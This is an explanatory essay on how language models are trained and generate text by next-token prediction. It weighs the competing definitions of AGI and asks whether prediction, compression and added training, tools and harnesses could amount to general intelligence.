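# Next-Token Prediction as a Route to Artificial General Intelligence, and the Case for Short AGI Timelines

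## How a language model is trained and how it writes

Large language models (LLMs) are the neural networks behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and most other AI systems that work with text. Developers train them mainly to assign probabilities to what comes next in a text. The models then use these probabilities to write answers one small piece at a time. Whether such systems can lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks, is among the most contested questions in the field. Anyone who expects AGI within a few years must assume either that language models are enough or that someone will soon find whatever they lack.

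It is partly right to call language models "just next-token predictors". Sceptics often argue from this description that they cannot become generally intelligent, but how much follows from it depends on what the prediction involves and what developers have since built around it.

### Tokens and whole texts

A token is the unit of text that a model takes in and puts out, usually a word or part of a word. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, gives "apple" as a single token and "un", "believ", "able" as three. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, explain that splitting words into pieces is a compromise between using whole words and using single characters. A vocabulary of whole words would be enormous and would still lack entries for new words, while a vocabulary of single characters is tiny but makes every text very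 long. Their sample sentence, "Leiden is beautiful in summer.", is six tokens when split into words, thirty when split into characters, and seven when split into pieces, since only "Leiden" has to be divided.

Developers choose the vocabulary before training starts. A common method, byte-pair encoding, begins with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches its target size. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of models with published data and code, reports a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens for the larger models.

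A language model is then a function. Its input is any finite sequence of tokens, and its output is one probability for each token in the vocabulary, all of them adding up to 1. That may look like a very short-sighted thing to compute. The chain rule of probability shows that it fixes much more:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Multiply the probability of each token, given the tokens before it, and the result is the probability of the entire text. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens, "the", "cat" and "sat", and a model with these outputs:

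| Text so far | the | cat | sat | Token that in fact came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | the |
| the | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | cat |
| the cat | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | sat |

The model gives "the cat sat" a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. If it gives "sat" a probability of 0.2 as the first token, "cat" 0.1 after "sat", and "the" 0.3 after "sat cat", then "sat cat the" has a probability of 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.006. The probabilities of all 27 possible three-token texts add up to 1.

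So a model of the next token is also a model of whole documents, and nothing in the probabilities limits it to looking one word ahead. But Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that this equivalence holds only if computation is unlimited. Their example is a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program that can write the sentence in any order can pick the primes first, multiply them, and fill in the product. A model that writes from left to right gets to the product first and has to factor it. Computer scientists generally assume that this is intractable when the number is the product of two very large primes.

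### The loss

Training needs a score for how good the probabilities are. The standard one is the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that in fact came next:

L = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

A lower loss is better. For "the cat sat" the three terms, in natural logarithms, are 0.693, 0.223 and 0.693, so the loss is 1.609 / 3, or about 0.536. A model that spread its probability evenly over the three tokens would have a loss of 1.099. Confident mistakes raise the loss sharply, since giving a probability of 0.01 to the token that follows adds a term of 4.6 for that position.

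After each batch of text, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how each of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network, also called weights) contributed to the loss, and the training program changes them slightly to lower it. If a change raises the last probability in the table from 0.5 to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.476. The right answer at every position is the next token in the text, so developers can use trillions of tokens without anyone having to label them.

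The loss cannot reach zero on ordinary text, because many continuations are legitimate. As the loss falls, the model gets closer to the process that generated the text. Cao and Vempala show that, for texts of n tokens, the fall in the loss multiplied by n equals the fall in the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's distribution over whole texts is from the true one.

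### Writing, one token at a time

To produce text, a program feeds the model a prompt, gets back the probabilities, picks a token, appends it, and feeds the longer text in again. Researchers call this autoregressive generation. With the toy model and an empty prompt, the program might draw a random number between 0 and 1 and choose "the" if it falls below 0.5, "cat" if it falls between 0.5 and 0.8, and "sat" if it is higher. If it draws 0.31, the text becomes "the". The model then gives the three words probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the program draws again. It stops when it picks a special end token or reaches a length limit.

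The rule for picking a token is separate from the model. A greedy rule always takes the most probable token. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the program draws a token. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which turns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that people who call LLM output the average of the internet confuse the distribution a model has learned with samples drawn from it under cautious product settings. A greedy rule can miss the most probable text because, as the survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) mentions, the most probable next token need not begin that text. For example, an opening with probability 0.5 whose best continuation has probability 0.4 gives a text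 with probability 0.20, while an opening at 0.3 with a continuation at 0.9 gives 0.27.

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) treats training and writing as two distinct modes. During training, the model always receives the correct earlier tokens, whatever it would have produced itself. This practice, called teacher forcing, is efficient because a single pass over a sequence yields a graded prediction at every position (K2-Horizon's pre-training sequences are 8,192 tokens long). When the model writes, it continues from the tokens it has already produced. If the toy model begins with "sat", it must carry on from there, even though its training text may rarely begin that way. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes this mismatch, called exposure bias, as a possible source of cascading errors.

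### What a system of 2026 adds

Frontier companies rarely release the data and decisions behind their models, so the clearest account of current training methods comes from open projects such as K2-Horizon and *Olmo 3* (2025), which makes every stage and data point of its training available. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 375 billion parameters. Its pre-training, the stage described so far, used 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature and took most of the computing power. The K2 Team then continued with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data, increasing the amount of text the model can take in at once to 512,000 tokens. About 10 trillion tokens of the pre-training data are synthetic, much of it text that other language models wrote, so "text from the internet" is no longer an accurate label for such data.

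A model that has only been pre-trained continues the text it is given, which is often not what a user wants. In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), Kelsey Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that was only pre-trained. The model continued with "and the first president ever to resign under fire". GPT-2 is weak by current standards, which explains the nonsense, but its failure to treat the words as a question has more to do with the missing later stages of training.

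Those later stages are called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on next-token prediction, using demonstrations of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* (2024) describes it, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the developers adjust the language model to score higher with that network. The adjustment changes the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned, so it can't simply be removed afterwards. It can also make the model worse at some tasks. GPT-4 scored 90 percent on an advanced-placement microeconomics exam before this step and 77 percent after it, although the two versions did about equally well across a broad set of tests.

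Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the human judge with a program that checks the model's work. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes it as a separate stage after fine-tuning and preference training. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a piece of code that has to pass tests. The program scores the attempt, and an update makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable. The K2 Team trained five copies of its largest model this way, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while abstaining where appropriate, and then merged their weights into a single model. Because the model learns from text it produced itself, the mismatch that teacher forcing creates does not arise at this stage. Researchers disagree about how much new ability this training adds.

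It has also changed what models write. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Each new token depends on all the text so far, so the model can use the steps it has already written to work out the next ones. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) credits OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, with showing that longer, trained reasoning could improve performance in mathematics and coding. The reasoning can be much longer than the answer. For part of its pre-training data, the K2 Team had another model complete writing tasks under rules that code can check, such as "the letter z should appear 32 times". In the responses that passed, the median length was 3,600 tokens for the reasoning and 465 for the answer.

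The software around a model is called a harness, and both Liu and van Duijn et al. define an agent as a model plus a harness. The model writes a specially formatted request, for instance to search the literature or run a program. The harness carries it out and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This loop can run for hours. Coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code work this way, and a harness can also combine several agents. In one called Rethlas, an agent running on GPT-5.5 writes proofs and another reviews them without seeing how they were produced. Liu reports that Rethlas correctly proved a conjecture about algebraic groups in 44 minutes, while GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave a wrong proof. Liu works with the group behind these systems and chose the cases, so they illustrate what a harness can do but are little evidence of how often it succeeds.

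### Four meanings of "next-token predictor"

Piper concludes that ChatGPT and Claude are not simply next-token predictors, because training a predictor was only the first step in making them. A reader replied under the article that LLMs are next-token predictors at every stage of production, and that fine-tuning merely shifts the distribution of predictions. They disagree less than the tone suggests, because Piper is describing how developers made the system and the reader is describing how it produces text. "Next-token predictor" can also refer to the network's internal workings or to the product that people use, and an argument that is sound for one of these meanings often fails for another.

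The term "next-token prediction" exactly describes the training task in pre-training, and it also describes supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to predict the text of a demonstration. It does not describe the training task in reinforcement learning, where there is no reference text and the model's finished attempts are scored.

Next-token prediction describes how both GPT-2 and K2-Horizon produce output, but the word "prediction" fits less well after reinforcement learning. In a pre-trained model, a probability of 0.8 for "cat" is an estimate of how often text continues that way. After reinforcement learning has adjusted the probability to favour whatever earned a reward, it is closer to a rule for what to do next. Lin makes a similar point about models in tool-using loops, where next-token prediction can serve as a policy for choosing actions.

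Training keeps whatever internal mechanisms lower the loss, and the task does not determine what those mechanisms are. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), compares this with evolution, which shaped human brains for survival and reproduction without making people think about reproduction when they do sums. He cites work at Anthropic on how Claude predicts line breaks, in which the network represents positions in a line as points on a six-dimensional helix and compares them by rotation. The analogy shows that a simple objective need not produce a simple mechanism, but showing that the mechanism amounts to understanding would take evidence from inside actual networks. The philosophical paper *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) similarly accepts "next token predictor" as a correct description of LLMs, given their objective,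 but argues that it is a mistake to say they are "just" that.

A deployed system combines the model with tools and a harness. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, which connected an existing OpenAI model to genomics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Limits on the model alone do not necessarily apply to the whole system. A model that cannot produce the factors of 49990139543 directly can write a few lines of code, have the harness run them, and copy out the result, although that program would also fail to factor the product of two very large primes.

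## What counts as AGI, and what a route to it could be

Whether a language model with tools and a harness could become an AGI depends on the definition of AGI, and definitions vary widely. Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain and can perform any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while other definitions require faculties that today's systems still lack.

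### The main definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that only matched humans would not qualify. The charter does not specify which humans, whether "most" means a share of tasks, working hours or wages, or whether manual work counts. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues infer in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) that OpenAI did not mean physical work, since it closed its robotics division in 2021. They object that economic value may miss abilities with no clear price, such as emotional intelligence. They also object that the definition seems to require deployment, although law or custom can keep a capable system out of a job.

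OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft needed a firmer definition. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, mention a leaked agreement that defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. A revised agreement of October 2025 requires an expert panel to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* raises the question of how the panel would decide. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restates OpenAI's mission to make AGI benefit everyone but doesn't define the term.

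Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with levels. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. Skilled adults are those who have the relevant skill, so only literate, fluent adults count when the task is writing English. To qualify as general, a system must reach its level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI in September 2023. They think that Competent AGI best fits most earlier definitions and that the definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to Exceptional AGI.

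Two of their rules are in tension. The rating covers "most" tasks, so a system can fail some and still earn it, but finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot is enough to show that it is not an AGI at a given level. They decline to specify what share of tasks is required, but expect it to be very high and probably below 100 percent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a different objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who say that the scale has only two grades of breadth, narrow and general, and would use five.

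*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI against "a well-educated adult" on ten broad abilities, each worth 10 percent. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that underlies most modern intelligence tests. A score of 100 percent counts as AGI.

| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
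| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights for the total score would be reasonable, and that a system with 90 percent overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the full profile of scores. The total also does not predict how much work a system could automate, because the tests cover what educated people can generally do and leave out the specialised know-how that employers pay for.

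DeepMind's later framework, by Burnell and colleagues, also has ten faculties, but it ranks a system against a representative sample of adults with at least an upper-secondary education. The median of that group is easier to reach than the median of people skilled at each task. The framework has no scores yet because Burnell and colleagues consider existing benchmarks inadequate, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

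François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, rejects the idea behind all these scales that intelligence is a collection of skills. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the tasks. By this definition, if two systems play a game equally well, the one that needed ten hours of practice is more intelligent than the one that needed ten thousand, other things being equal. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, applies a similar standard when he tells Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet.

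Forecasters need criteria that somebody can check. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, a "weakly general" AI is one unified system that does four things:

- It passes a text-based Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Silver Prize.
- It scores 90 percent on a robust set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to.
- It reaches the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
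- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explores all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

To count as the platform's "first general AI", a system has to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, and assemble a detailed model car from the instructions. It also has to average 90 percent on a large collection of exam questions, with no subject below 75 percent, and solve 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

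*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) uses a much more demanding standard. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panelists forecast whether most of the panel will agree that such a system exists.

### One uneven model under every definition

Suppose that a frontier model of 2026 solves open problems in mathematics and writes good software, yet gets some elementary problems wrong. It has no body, and it keeps nothing from its work except notes that its harness stores. This model is a composite, but people on both sides of the debate report the same unevenness. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, 2026) accepts reports that language models have correctly solved some of the problems that the mathematician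 Paul Erdős left open. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* discusses how systems that exceed people on advanced mathematics can sometimes fail at elementary-school problems. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calls the technology "very jagged" and says it struggles with some very basic tasks, according to R&D World.

| Definition | Does the model meet it? | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Most economically valuable work | Not shown | Autonomy and reliability in ordinary jobs |
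| Emerging AGI | Yes | Broad ability at or above an unskilled person's level |
| Competent AGI | Disputed | How many failures "most tasks" allows, and whether stored notes count as learning |
| Ten-ability score of 100% | No | Memory, and any remaining gaps in sight, sound and speed |
| Efficient acquisition of new skills | Not shown | How much data and practice each new skill takes |
| Metaculus, weakly general | Not shown | The limits on training data and on practice at the game |
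| Metaculus, first general | No | The model car |
| 90th-percentile professional | No | A single occupation below the mark |

Memory, physical skill and the difference between "most" and "every" decide more of these verdicts than mathematical research or elementary errors do. Mathematical research adds nothing to the ten-ability score, because GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics and a later model that proves new theorems cannot earn more. Elementary errors that spoil the work disqualify a model if the standard is "every occupation", but a model can make many of them and still meet a standard of "most tasks". Two people using different definitions can therefore agree on everything the model does and still disagree on whether it is an AGI.

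### Claims that AGI is already here

The most careful argument that AGI already exists is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026 by Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks of the University of California San Diego. They argue that current language models qualify, starting from a common informal definition of AGI, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". In their view, general intelligence cannot require perfection or mastery of every field, since no person has either, and it cannot require a humanlike mechanism, since the human brain is only one way to build a mind. They therefore judge it by behaviour, as people do with each other. Johnson, writing for their university, describes three tiers of evidence: adequate conversation, then expert performance such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several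 fields, then revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues say that frontier models have reached the first two, and that few humans reach the third.

Philosophers replied under the Daily Nous post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* within hours or days. Daniel Story noticed that the definition in the comment by Chen and his co-authors seems to shift. It begins with the cognitive tasks that humans do, then treats counting tasks that involve a body as human-centred bias. Chen and his co-authors could answer that motor control is not cognitive, or that "almost all" leaves room for it, but either answer makes the argument depend on which tasks are counted.

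Tim Maudlin argued against judging intelligence by behaviour alone. A large enough look-up table could, in principle, store a good reply to every typed input, yet nobody would call it intelligent. How a system produces its answers is therefore evidence about whether it is intelligent. We have such evidence about other people because we know they have human brains. Maudlin's example refutes the idea that good output is intelligence by definition, but it has less force against Morris and colleagues, who define AGI by what a system can do and set aside whether it thinks or understands. Employers would have reason to use a look-up table that could do most jobs, even if it weren't intelligent.

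Quattrociocchi and colleagues object to both the evidence and the definition. Developers can train models on a benchmark or on data that closely resemble it, so high scores may not carry over to slightly different situations. In one experiment they cite, language models often matched people's final ratings of news sources but stayed confident where the evidence was thin, while people were more cautious. This is useful evidence because a score based only on the ratings would not show the difference. Their claim that models can reliably perform only a small fraction of the tasks in typical jobs is weaker as an argument about 2026, because it rests on analyses from 2023, before agents could work for hours. They are partly right about the history of the definition. Burnell and colleagues quote the description in the book for which Legg suggested the term, and it includes a system learning to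 solve problems that were unknown to it when it was created.

An earlier version of the claim used a lower bar for AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote in 2023 that the language models of the time were already AGI because they could do an open-ended range of things without direct training. Agüera y Arcas tells Musser that generality is separate from level of ability, since a calculator is superhuman but narrow and early language models were general but barely articulate. Morris and colleagues accept the distinction and place this view at Emerging AGI, but they don't think a system that writes code and does mathematics unreliably is good enough yet for a higher level.

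Company executives tend to use their own definitions. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that AGI had been achieved, but he meant an agent that makes a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia at zero. Brockman said in 2026 that he was "basically 70 to 80% there". He expected AGI within a couple of years, and thought it would still be uneven but could do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. His percentage is an opinion, so it isn't comparable with the 57 percent that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 on their tests. According to Musser, OpenAI said when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived or be imminent. Ben Goertzel, who helped to establish the term AGI, found that Astra only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

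Hanna and Bender would drop the term AGI, which they call a vague label whose definitions mostly serve the financial interests of those who claim to be building it. They argue that it leads governments to believe that a program for predicting words can repair social services or solve climate change, and that it helps executives escape accountability. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) likewise argues against making AGI the field's goal. The $100 billion criterion and Huang's app support Hanna and Bender's complaint about self-serving definitions. The complaint does not apply well to the ten-ability score, which is specific enough for a company to fail, and dropping the term would not settle what these systems will be able to do.

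### Three claims about the route

People who say that language models "lead to AGI" may be making any of three claims, and evidence against one often does not refute the others.

| Claim | What it says | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | More next-token pre-training would by itself produce AGI | An ability that AGI requires and that stays missing however far pre-training goes |
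| Foundation | A next-token predictor can be the core of an AGI once developers add other training, tools and memory | A required ability that no such addition supplies, though systems with a different core acquire it |
| Research tool | Language models can speed up the research that finds AGI, whatever AGI turns out to be built from | Research on the missing abilities going no faster with language models than without them |

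The sufficiency claim is the strongest and the hardest to test on current products, because developers no longer stop at pre-training. GPT-5 scored thirty points higher than GPT-4, but post-training contributed an unknown part of that gain, so the gain is not evidence for the claim. Both models scored zero on storing new memories, which is evidence against the claim if AGI has to include that ability. A model whose weights stay fixed after training can hold new information only in its input, and more pre-training does not change that. The charter has no separate requirement for memory, so a defender of sufficiency could still hope that very long inputs would be enough for most paid work.

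Gary Marcus's main objection is to this claim. R&D World quotes him as saying that sequence prediction is "just one of the things the mind does", and he favours hybrid systems with specialised parts. A language model could still be one of those parts, even a central one. Agüera y Arcas is closer to the foundation claim, since he relies on the ability of language models to call on other computational modules where they are weak. His description of language as an "AGI-complete" task may suggest the opposite view, because it means that mastering language opens up a much broader capacity.

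Brockman gives the engineering argument for the foundation claim. He says a better pre-trained model makes every later stage easier because it starts out more capable and makes fewer mistakes while learning from its own attempts. The claim must require the predictor to keep doing a large share of the thinking, because if developers could add anything and still call the predictor the core, no result would count against the claim.

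Definitions of AGI also differ on whether a system's tools should count. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, partly because companies often do not disclose how the pieces fit together. They admit that, awkwardly, a model then seems to become more intelligent when it gets a better harness, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter and regard a search tool that makes up for unreliable recall, or a huge input window that stands in for lasting memory, as a workaround that hides a missing ability. The same assistant could therefore support the foundation claim under the first framework but not under the second.

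The research-tool claim does not require a language model to be anything like an AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues separately define "Recursive AI" as a system that carries out the entire process of AI research and development without human input, and they say it may come before or after AGI. Such a system could presumably do that work without recognising a musical beat, which is part of their test for AGI. The research-tool claim requires even less, since human researchers can stay in charge as long as the work goes faster. Goertzel says that Astra only does more quickly what he could do himself. That is a reason not to call it AGI, but this speed-up is the kind of help the research-tool claim needs.

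## Whether predicting text well requires a model of the world

Both the sufficiency claim and the foundation claim depend on what a network has to learn in order to predict text. If word statistics alone gave it a very low loss, nobody would have much reason to expect it to reason about anything else. The usual argument that it must learn more has four steps:

1. Text comes from processes in the world, such as people seeing things, wanting things and working things out.
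2. Predicting such text almost perfectly requires modelling the processes behind it.
3. Training drives networks towards such prediction.
4. Training therefore gives networks an understanding of the world.

### The argument from prediction

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024, gave the argument's best-known example in a 2022 interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* On the last page of a detective novel, the detective is about to name the culprit, and the next word is the name. Sutskever said a very good predictor might narrow it down to two or three characters, but only by going deep into the meaning of the novel. He added that "understanding" is a nebulous concept, whereas anyone can measure how well a network guesses the next word and try to improve it. He was more definite on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in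 March 2023, where he said that to predict the next token well, you have to "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token".

Williamson (2026) gives a mathematical example in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, the notes to a public lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians. He hides a symbol in a proof from Robin Hartshorne's textbook *Algebraic Geometry*. From the paragraph alone, a mathematician can tell that the symbol must stand for a point, but not which point. Somebody who knows some geometry and has read the previous page can be almost certain which point it is. Williamson contrasts this with a word hidden in the opening of a 1909 algebra book, in a sentence about a monkey called Genius, where the reader has little context and can only guess which word is most likely. The proof shows that predicting a single token can take any amount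 of understanding, although Williamson says most people picture next-token prediction as something like the monkey sentence.

A network that only memorised text would predict new text poorly, because it is easy to invent sensible phrases that nobody has published. When Williamson wrote his notes, for example, a Google search found no page containing "tickled an echidna". A network has to generalise to give such phrases reasonable probabilities, but it could do so from grammar and from which words usually appear together, without representing anything about echidnas.

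Understanding also matters unusually much for the tokens chosen in the novel and proof examples. Suppose the novel is 100,000 tokens long and has four plausible suspects. A predictor that gives each suspect a probability of 0.25 adds log 4, or 1.39, to its total loss at the culprit's name, while one that has solved the crime adds almost nothing. Solving the crime therefore lowers the average loss per token by only 0.000014, so a network could predict novels extremely well without ever identifying the culprit. A defender can reply that following the plot helps predict thousands of other words, and that trillions of tokens of training text contain many small mysteries. That seems right, but the argument then depends on how close training gets to perfect prediction and on which regularities a network learns along the way.

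Researchers do find that the loss falls in a regular way as developers add parameters and data. Williamson gives the usual formula:

L = L∞ + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and L∞ is the part of the loss that no predictor can remove. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to experiments. The formula supports the premise that training moves networks towards better prediction, although each further improvement of the same size requires a larger increase in parameters or data. Williamson notes that there is little theory to explain the exponents. The formula also doesn't show which abilities a network has at a given loss.

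In the interview with Patel, Sutskever expected next-token prediction to go very far, but thought it quite likely that AGI would take a somewhat different form and combine several older ideas. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he later described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected another age of research from 2026.

### Prediction as compression

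The idea that predicting text is linked to knowledge is much older than neural language models. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, measured how well people can guess the next letter of an unfamiliar passage. In one trial the subject guessed 89 of 129 letters and spaces correctly, with most of the errors at the beginnings of words and syllables. In another, the subject kept guessing each character until it was right, and needed one guess for 79 of 102 characters. With no preceding text, the best first guess, a space, is right 18 percent of the time, but with 100 preceding characters the subject's first guess was right in 80 of 100 cases.

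Shannon used these guesses to estimate the entropy of English, which is the average number of bits per character that the best possible predictor would need. If all 27 characters were equally likely, the entropy would be about 4.76 bits. He estimated that it was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits given 100 characters of context, and suspected that structure spanning paragraphs and chapters would lower it further. The samples were small, and he acknowledged considerable sampling error. He credited the subjects' success to their implicit knowledge of words, idioms, clichés and grammar, but the experiment cannot separate this knowledge of language from knowledge of what the passages were about.

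Shannon also showed why a good predictor is a good compressor. He replaced every letter that the subject guessed correctly with a dash. The resulting text still contains all the information in the original, because an identical twin of the subject would make the same guesses and could fill in every dash. The better the twins predict, the fewer letters one has to send the other.

A method called arithmetic coding does the same with probabilities. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible tokens in proportion to their probabilities. In the toy model that wrote "the cat sat", the interval for "the" runs from 0 to 0.5. The sender divides that interval again using the next set of probabilities, and so on, which leaves 0.05 to 0.45 for "the cat" and 0.25 to 0.45 for "the cat sat". The sender then needs only enough binary digits to specify an interval inside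 the last one. The digits 010 stand for 0.25 to 0.375, so three bits are enough. The improbable "sat cat the" has an interval 0.006 wide and needs at least eight bits. A receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the text. In general, a text with probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits, so lowering the loss is equivalent to shortening the compressed file.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) turned language models into compressors using arithmetic coding. One of them, Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind had trained on text, compressed a gigabyte each of Wikipedia, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, not counting the model's own size.

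| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, for files of any kind | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| PNG, for images | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% |
| FLAC, for audio | 89.5% | 61.9% | 30.9% |
| Network with 3.2 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% |
| Chinchilla | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |

In the paper's abstract, Chinchilla compresses images to 43.4 percent of their original size and speech to 16.4 percent. These figures are lower than those in the paper's results, but Chinchilla ranks first with either set. The advantage disappears if the receiver does not already have the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so sending it with the data would bring the total to about 14,000 percent of the data's original size.

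Chinchilla was trained on text and code, so it is surprising that it beat compressors designed for pictures and sound. Its weights did not change during the test, so it must have picked up the regularities of each 2,048-byte chunk while reading it, which the small Wikipedia network could not do. This shows that training on text can produce a general skill at finding patterns, but not that Chinchilla represented the things in the pictures. When Delétang and colleagues had it continue photographs from their left halves, row by row, the results were incoherent, though less noisy than gzip's. Gzip also shrinks Wikipedia to a third of its size, and no one thinks it understands the text, so the equivalence of prediction and compression cannot by itself settle where understanding begins.

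The equivalence between prediction and compression makes the premise about near-perfect prediction precise. Delétang and colleagues describe Ray Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which averages the forecasts of every possible program, giving a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). If one of those programs is the process that generates the text, the ideal predictor needs at most ℓ bits more than that program to encode the text, however long the text is. In the long run, it therefore predicts as well as the process itself. But no computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, and the result does not establish what a finite network learns as training gradually lowers its loss.

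### What minimising the loss guarantees

Cao and Vempala prove a result about networks of limited size. Training scores a model one token at a time, and they ask whether someone who looks at many tokens together could still tell the model's text from real text.

Their test uses what they call a distinguisher, a program that reads the opening of a document and the next k tokens, and outputs 1 if it finds a fault and 0 if it does not. One distinguisher might look for unclosed brackets, and another for mistakes in a sum. Its advantage is how much more often it outputs 1 for the model's continuations than for the genuine ones, averaged over all positions in the training documents. A simple bound connects the advantage with the loss. If δ is the gap between the model's loss and the lowest possible loss, no distinguisher can have an advantage greater than

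√(k × δ / 2)

This bound guarantees an advantage below 0.1 over 100 tokens only if the gap is at most 0.0002. Nobody can check whether a real model is that close, because nobody knows the lowest possible loss for ordinary text. Even a gap that small is fourteen times the difference that the culprit's name made to the loss in the 100,000-token novel.

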